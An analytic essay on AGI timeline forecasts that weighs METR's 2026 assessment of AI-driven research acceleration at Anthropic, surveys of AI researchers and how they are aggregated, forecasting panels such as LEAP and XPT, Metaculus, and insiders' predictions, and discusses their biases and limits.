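Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

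Five days after METR published the assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group now put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

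METR's findings were the largest single reason. The group calculated that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They also ran several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
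| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid 2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than it appears, because most of them depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions. The February date also comes from a model that had just failed badly, and the reason for that failure was uncertain.

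*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the inference from METR's findings to the forecast. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models as the explanation for the acceleration, but not growth in the computation used for experiments. As researchers become more productive, a company would naturally give them more experiments to run, so some of the acceleration may come from hardware. Tadepalli also finds the reported speed-ups hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use its latest AI rather than an older model. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. That speed-up is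 relative to an older model rather than to no AI, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates lead to large differences in the arrival date.

### Other signs of progress in late 2026

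Evidence from outside Anthropic also points to rapid progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. The same month, OpenAI published data on its pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from the data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

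The mathematical results are easier to interpret because a proof is either right or wrong. Earlier in 2026, AI disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared the same month.

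METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that compared two models directly. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, in which progress could be measured by timing the program.

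### Benchmarks, jobs and new ideas

Success on a benchmark may not carry over to a job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the horizons OpenAI and Google reported for AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the forecast dates by about 20 months, because 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap has been widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than the one used in the forecasts, but this evidence covers only five months at one company.

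The speed of progress also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

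Coding is also only part of AI research. Wiblin (2026) argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that free and instant programming might speed up AI research only modestly, because other steps would still limit the pace. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a company may need more and more AI help just to keep its old pace. The AI Futures Project first left out this effect, and including it pushed its forecast dates back by one to two years.

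Progress could stall for lack of ideas. If AGI can be reached through many small, measurable improvements, automated researchers may well find them. But if it requires a new way of thinking about intelligence, comparable to the original idea of neural networks, a system that is very good at running experiments might still not come up with it. The AI proofs weaken this objection, since at least one of them connected distant fields in a new way, but they do not remove it, because people had already chosen the problem and a proof can be checked.

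Growth in inputs also has a limit. Wiblin notes that the industry has expanded partly by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. At current rates, AI would use a huge fraction of all three by about 2032, and a single model might cost $1 trillion or more to train. After that, growth would depend on building new factories, so progress would probably continue but more slowly.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

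Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argued in 2026 that most people should spread their credence over a wide range of years rather than hold short or long timelines. Well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and a narrow forecast leaves almost no room for those who disagree to be right. Forecasters are also less certain than their headline dates suggest. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its middle 80% stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050.

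Ord's median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

In July he listed 14 common errors in thinking about timelines, several of which apply to the models above. Forecasters extend a trend without knowing how far it has to go to reach AGI. They assume that the current benchmark is the last one, although AI has repeatedly mastered a test and then turned out to lack some other ability. They assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate and that different abilities will arrive together. They treat AI research as mere programming, or as a climb in which each small improvement leads to the next. They also present an estimate of when AGI could exist as a forecast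 of when it will exist.

Other errors on his list involve misjudging AI systems. People can be impressed by a model and miss mistakes that only a specialist would notice. They can also confuse intelligence with capability. A brilliant graduate has more raw ability than most company directors but lacks the experience to run the company, some of which takes years to acquire.

The remaining errors come from how people use forecasts. They focus on a single date and ignore the error bars, dismiss experts who disagree, and compare forecasts that use the same word for different things. Some treat uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual. Others choose the plan they would regret least, even if another would do more good.

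The argument from disagreement is weaker when one side has evidence that the other lacks, and Ord made his case before METR's work at Anthropic. Someone who trusts METR's findings has a reason to put more probability on the next few years. Ruling out a much later arrival is harder to justify. In August, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, but he still gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

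### From the next decade to the next two centuries

For a two-century forecast, the main value of this evidence is that it raises the chance that present methods lead to AGI at all. Call that chance q, and let r be the chance that some other route leads there by 2226 if present methods fail. Then:

P(AGI by 2226) = q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose q is 85% and r is 35%, the figure that Davidson's central first-trial probability gave for 200 more years. The total is then 90%. With q at 50% it would be only 68%, so progress matters a great deal in raising q to 85%. Once q is 85%, whether present methods succeed in 2028 or 2048 makes no difference to the total, and the rest depends on r. If r is 80%, the total rises from 90% to 97%. We can't determine r from doubling times measured in 2026, because r applies only if the trend has already failed. Even 35% may be too high, since the failure of such a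 large effort would be evidence that AGI is very hard.

The AI Futures forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the chance of a lasting ban or a civilizational collapse still has to be subtracted from the total probability.

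## What AI researchers say in surveys

Trends measured in 2026 cannot show what would happen if present methods failed, so a two-century forecast also needs judgment, and AI researchers are the obvious people to ask. In most surveys since 2012, they have given human-level AI an even chance of arriving within about fifty years, but their answers to one version of the question have repeatedly put that even chance about a century or more away. None of the main surveys included a direct question about the next two hundred years, so any figure for that horizon depends on how analysts used the answers.

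### Early polls and the people who said "never"

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied.

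Müller and Bostrom used the looser definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

For a long horizon, the "never" answers are the most useful part of the survey. Seven people (4.1%) answered "never" for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, which means they thought it would always be less likely than not. Twenty-eight (16.5%) gave that answer for the 90% year, which means they saw a more than 10% chance that HLMI would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their medians. Counting them as later than any date hardly changes the median for the 50% year. But it leaves only about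 42% of respondents with a 90% year of 2075 or earlier, so the median for the 90% year must be later than the published one.

People who thought the question foolish may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To see whether the absence of people like him had skewed the result, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for an answer and got three, too few to settle the matter. Two expected HLMI earlier than was typical of their group, and the third gave a later year for a 50% chance of HLMI than the group's median.

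In an earlier poll with different wording, far more people answered "never". At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, 123 participants voted on when machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Fifty (41%) chose more than 50 years, and another fifty chose never. That wording could easily include consciousness or emotion, while Müller and Bostrom asked only about doing jobs. The two polls also reached different people, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

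### The surveys from 2016 to 2023

The AI Impacts surveys used the stricter, "every task" definition of HLMI. The organization and its collaborators surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Other respondents to the same surveys received the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
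|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers from two of the same conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all the tasks people can do.

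Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years in the future, no matter when they are made. The surveys fit this pattern only loosely. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. That date hardly moved for six years, then shifted 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

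Part of the jump could have come from a change in the sample, because the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences with those who had not. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months, so researchers do seem to have changed their minds.

### How three answers become one curve

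Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. About half were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years for each. The rest were given fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimated the probability for each. A combined date such as 2047 is not a median or an average of the dates people gave.

Three points do not make a full forecast, so the analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers control it, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. The cumulative version starts at 0% today and climbs toward 100%, quickly for an optimist and slowly for a skeptic. As AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains, the aggregate forecast is the average of all these curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability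 that the milestone arrives within t years, and N people answered, then:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The combined forecast is an equal mixture that gives every respondent the same weight. A combined probability of 50% does not mean that the typical respondent said 50%. The mixture would also give 50% if half the respondents were certain of HLMI by 2047 and the other half were certain it would come later.

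Averaging probabilities rather than years keeps a few very late dates from dominating the result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because nobody could name a year before the survey and some people named years many centuries after it.

Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of the 17,793 answers in the 2023 survey because the probabilities fell as the dates got later. They replaced "never" or "infinity" with 100 million years when someone gave one of those answers instead of a number of years, and found that the exact number made no difference.

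### Reading the curve at one and two centuries

The FAOL forecast reached 50% in 2116, 93 years after the survey, so it must be slightly above 50% in 2123, a century after the survey. This is the only long-range figure that the published dates nearly determine. The others depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curves.

Suppose Dana was asked about fixed periods and gave HLMI a 12% chance within 10 years, 23% within 20 and 40% within 40. A gamma curve fits these answers almost exactly. Extended further, the curve gives a 72% chance within 100 years and 92% within 200. But Dana gave no opinion beyond 40 years. She may think that if HLMI has not arrived by then, it probably never will. Roughly half of the HLMI respondents were also asked about fixed periods, and their answers don't show how their curves should continue after 2063.

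The fixed-probability group gave more information about the distant future, since they were asked for the year by which the probability would reach 90%. But a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent a lasting chance that human-level AI never arrives. If someone answers 2060 for 50% and "never" for 90%, the fitted curve can only spread the remaining probability over a very long period.

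To see how much this matters, we can draw two different curves through each pair of published dates. One is a single gamma distribution. The other assumes that a fifth of the total probability belongs to "never" and uses a gamma distribution for the rest. Both pass through the 10% and 50% years from the 2023 survey:

| Curve | By 2123 | By 2223 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, single gamma curve | 95% | 99.8% |
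| HLMI, with a fifth on "never" | 79% | 80% |
| FAOL, single gamma curve | 52% | 77% |
| FAOL, with a fifth on "never" | 52% | 71% |

These curves are illustrations, not the survey's own mixture. The single-curve figures for HLMI are probably too high, because averaging respondents who expect it early with those who expect it late produces a longer tail than one gamma curve has. The 2023 results still clearly imply that HLMI is likely within two centuries, provided that science continues without major disruption, but they don't establish where between 80% and 99% the probability lies.

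The figures for FAOL are lower even after 200 years, so the choice of question could still change the final probability by ten or twenty percentage points.

### When the wording changes the answer

The gap between HLMI and FAOL has persisted across surveys, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Oddly, the combined forecasts from 2023 also put the full automation of surgeons and of AI researchers later than HLMI, although both jobs consist of tasks.

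These questions went to different people, so the difference in answers does not show that any individual was inconsistent. The FAOL respondents considered particular occupations first, and thinking about a surgeon's actual work may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, the later dates could be the more careful ones. Picturing occupations may also have led respondents to consider licensing, trust and slow adoption, despite the instructions.

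Forecasts also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named the year for a fixed probability gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, while those who named probabilities for fixed periods gave it a 50% chance by 2057. Grace and colleagues assigned the two forms at random, so differences in respondents' opinions are unlikely to explain the gap. Asking about fixed periods also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The published date of 2047 combines the answers to both forms.

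In a third approach, Grace and colleagues estimated timelines indirectly. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Assuming each area kept progressing at the rate its researchers reported, the median time left to human-level performance in that area was 19 years. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, so this estimate is probably too long. But an area such as speech recognition can reach human level before AI in general does, and nobody knows how many areas would have to reach it first.

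Grace and colleagues accept that these effects count against the accuracy of their results. If small changes in a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the average of thousands of answers is a poor guide. A larger sample does not help, because it reduces uncertainty about researchers' average answer to a particular question, not about whether that answer is right.

### Who answered

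For the 2023 survey, the team found working email addresses for 18,459 researchers, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. This response rate is normal for a survey of its size, but the people who replied could differ greatly from those who did not.

The team tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting who took part. They first tested the survey on two small groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered payment to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave people little chance to join or stay away because of their opinions. But it did name some of the researchers and link to earlier surveys in the series.

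After the survey, the team used public information to compare 369respondents with 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These imbalances would distort the forecast only if the underrepresented groups held different views about timing, and the team mostly found no sign that they did. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. The main exception was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to take part.

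Grace and colleagues also considered whether enthusiasts made up a large share of respondents. This is unlikely, since only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Most of the forecasts therefore came from people who had not studied the question closely.

These checks are better than most surveys can offer, but they mainly compare jobs, places and careers. Two professors with the same background can disagree about whether AGI is a sensible idea, and the one who thinks it isn't may not respond. Even if everyone responded, the results could still be biased because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people who become AI researchers may be more optimistic about AI's potential than equally well-informed people who chose another field.

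Interviews suggest that researchers' employers may affect their views more than the survey found. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All accepted that AI might improve itself, but they disagreed about when, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. The 2023 survey underrepresented industry researchers, so such a divide would have made its estimated dates too late. But 25 interviews are a small basis for that conclusion, and the two groups' views may have diverged since 2023.

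### Experts in AI, but not in forecasting

Being able to build AI systems doesn't necessarily make researchers good at predicting when much better ones will be built. Research on forecasting has often found that specialists predict their own fields poorly, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. The respondents also disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Many seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

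Grace and colleagues reply that researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses are still among the better ones available. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are bad. Averaging works when the errors are independent, because guesses that are too early then cancel out those that are too late. It does not remove an error that the whole field shares, and there is now an example of one in mathematics.

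The 2023 survey included two milestones in research mathematics:

- AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans".
- AI routinely and autonomously proves theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish, and comes up with the theorems itself.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. It gave the same chance of AI proving theorems autonomously by shortly before that year, and of AI solving a famous problem by shortly after it. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it did either.

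The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, so the forecast of around 2050 for famous problems was about twenty years too late. A strict judge might ask how much people helped with the proof, but that would hardly make the forecast accurate. It is less clear whether AI has reached the milestone for autonomous theorems, because that requires AI to choose what is worth proving.

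Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 panel of experts who disagreed about how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Mathematics is one of the areas in which AI has improved fastest, and HLMI also requires machines to repair plumbing and look after patients, so it would be a mistake to move the HLMI date twenty years earlier to match. Researchers have also been too optimistic by the field's own later judgment, since later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey. Still, the mathematics example shows that the combined forecast can be wrong by decades within three years, which is a good reason not to rely on it for the near future. Forecasting too late a date matters much less for the two-century question, because correcting the error could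 only make AGI by 2226 more likely.

### Surveys that ask about belief

In other surveys, researchers say whether they agree with a statement, and the results are easy to mistake for probabilities. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

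The 76% is a share of people, so it doesn't imply that AGI has a 24% chance of arriving. It also doesn't show how confident any of them were. Someone who gives scaling a 40% chance and someone who gives it 1% could both answer "unlikely". The statement also concerns only one route to AGI and sets no deadline. Suppose Elena gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2226 and thinks that, if it fails, other methods have a 90% chance of succeeding by then. She belongs to the 76%, but her total probability of AGI by 2226 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 92%. The answers also predate the rapid progress of 2026, which might have changed some of them.

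University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. Asked whether AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. This appears to be closer to the two-century question, but "inevitably" implies certainty and the question has no deadline. A researcher who gives AGI a 95% chance should therefore disagree, while one who is sure that AGI will come in the year 2700 should agree, even though that is well beyond two centuries.

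The result is compatible with a wide range of average probability estimates. Suppose those who agreed give AGI within two centuries a 99% chance. If those who disagreed give it 50% and everyone else gives it 80%, the average is 82%. If those who disagreed give it 5% and everyone else gives it 30%, the average is 59%.

Agreement may also partly reflect attitudes toward the technology. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. They may favor speed because they think AGI is coming anyway, or wanting AGI may make it easier for them to believe it is coming. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an analysis of what worried the respondents most, the UCL team wrote that the value of the answers did not lie in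 their predictive power.

How fast researchers want AI to progress may affect whether AGI arrives. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of those asked said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed, and 38% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not prove that opinion has shifted.

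It is unclear whether the HLMI forecasts account for the possibility of a lasting ban. The question ruled out "negative" disruptions, but a researcher who thought a ban would be good for humanity might not have counted it as one.

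## What forecasting panels and insiders say, and how their forecasts have done

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, include some forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and reward accuracy where they can. By contrast, nobody scores the answers AI researchers give to a one-off survey. The largest recent panel puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at about 80%. AI company leaders and people who work on AI safety mostly expect it by the mid-2030s.

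### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report recruiting 339 experts of the kind policymakers consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters take the same surveys. Most earned that label by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

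In the eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

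These years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the experts' figures become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

Unlike the HLMI question, the institute's published wording does not exclude major disruptions, so the 80% should already allow for wars, economic collapse and bans. The chance of AGI by 2226 can't be lower than this 80% chance by 2100. The remaining 20% covers both a later arrival and no arrival, and the panelists did not say how they would divide it. The chance by 2226 would be 85% if a quarter of that 20% belonged to the years between 2100 and 2226, and 95% if three quarters did.

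Panelists' expectations have been rising. In the first and eighth surveys, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among those who answered both times, in nine months the average rating rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Experts now give AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8.

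### Forecasting what other panelists will say

The LEAP question is about the panel's future opinion so that the institute can score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2050 about whether AGI exists, but the institute can count how many panelists think it does.

This method led to a mistake in the report on the first surveys. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. Experts' answers for rapid progress averaged 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, the candidate's chance of winning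 the election might be 70% or 90%.

Connacher Murphy replied that asking about the panel's future votes lets the institute reward accuracy, but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also thought the scenarios could have pushed people toward expecting faster progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Murphy answered that panelists who expected less could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level.

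Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100 to show how much presentation can affect answers. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The medians differ by a factor of 750,000, so a very small probability from a survey may depend more on the answer format than on what people believe.

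The 2026 question about AGI asked for a probability, so the confusion between votes and chances does not arise. But the probability that a majority will *agree* that AGI exists is still not quite the probability that it will exist. Let a be a panelist's probability of AGI before 2100, x the chance that the majority would recognize it, and y the chance that the majority would announce AGI when there was none. Then:

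P(majority agrees) = a × x + (1 − a) × y

Suppose a panelist answers 80%. If she is sure that the majority would recognize AGI but sees a 20% chance of a false announcement if AGI has not arrived, her probability of AGI is 75%. If she rules out a false announcement but sees a 10% chance that the majority would never accept real AGI, her probability is about 89%. Both possibilities are realistic, because Chen and colleagues already say human-level AI exists and their critics deny it.

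### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran for four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other catastrophic risks worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by various dates, that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median answers, shown here beside the figures implied by LEAP.

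| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT (2022) | 21% | 75% |
| Experts, XPT (2022) | 46% | 85% |
| Superforecasters, LEAP (2026) | A little over 40% | 80% |
| Experts, LEAP (2026) | 40% | 80% |

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between the two projects, superforecasters' probability for 2050 roughly doubled, while their probability for 2100 rose by only five percentage points. Experts' probabilities fell slightly for both dates. The small changes mean little, because the projects worded the question differently and polled different groups, and only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the XPT question. Still, more than three years of rapid progress seem to have led superforecasters to expect AGI sooner, while making them only slightly more confident that it will arrive this century.

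Two other groups of forecasters gave similar answers for 2100. In 2022, superforecasters at the firm Good Judgment put the chance at 60%, and in January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety put it at 81%.

A follow-up survey suggested that XPT participants' views were unsettled. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years. The group's median probability that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. If every forecaster were consistent, the median for 2100 could not be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

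Superforecasters proved themselves mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. They may be less prone to groupthink than specialists, but there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts many decades ahead. Expecting the world to stay roughly as it is works well for most questions about the coming year, but badly when a technology is improving exponentially.

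### The Metaculus forecasts

Anyone can submit a forecast to Metaculus. In 2026 about 1,900 people had contributed to its question about the first "general AI system". The median date was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test in which the judge tries to expose it as a machine. According to The Decoder, it must also have expertise in various fields and be able to assemble a car from instructions or a demonstration. A system could meet these criteria well before reaching HLMI.

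The median forecast has been volatile. The Decoder reported that it once moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. It was April 2030 in early 2025 and June 2033 by late October 2025, according to figures shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020). A year later it was back to around 2030.

The closest thing to a two-century forecast from any of these groups comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In early 2025, the community gave a 1.7% chance to dates after December 2199, which implies a 98.3% chance by then. This figure deserves little weight. Few of today's forecasters will be alive when the question closes in 2199, so they gain nothing by thinking carefully about the far end of the distribution. If civilization collapses first, nobody will be left to penalize them for ignoring that possibility. People who choose to forecast AGI on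 the site are also likely to be unusually interested in it.

### Safety leaders and company leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. The 59 published answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, with a median of 2033. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer-based jobs alone, and one of them put the difference at one to three years.

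The range is narrow largely because of who attended. People who don't expect AGI until the next century have less reason to make AI safety their career, so few of them would reach the top of the field. One critic also complained that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for their shared outlook and given them memos that reinforced it. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, which may be true but doesn't address how people enter the field. The answers help show what safety leaders are planning for, but they are weak evidence that AGI after 2045 is unlikely and no evidence about its probability by 2226.

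Company leaders have given even earlier dates. In a November 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues described prominent lab leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. TechCrunch reported in late October 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the company to have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

These leaders see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build, which gives them an advantage in predicting the next year or two. But predicting early dates also helps them attract investors, customers and staff. And even if they are all sincere, people who thought AGI was a hundred years away would have been less likely to start a company to build it.

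### Predictions that were too early

The best-known failed predictions came from some of the founders of AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match 39 years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

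By a demanding standard such as HLMI, Simon's second prediction has not come true after 61 years, more than three times as long as he allowed. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, but their expertise did not prevent a very large error.

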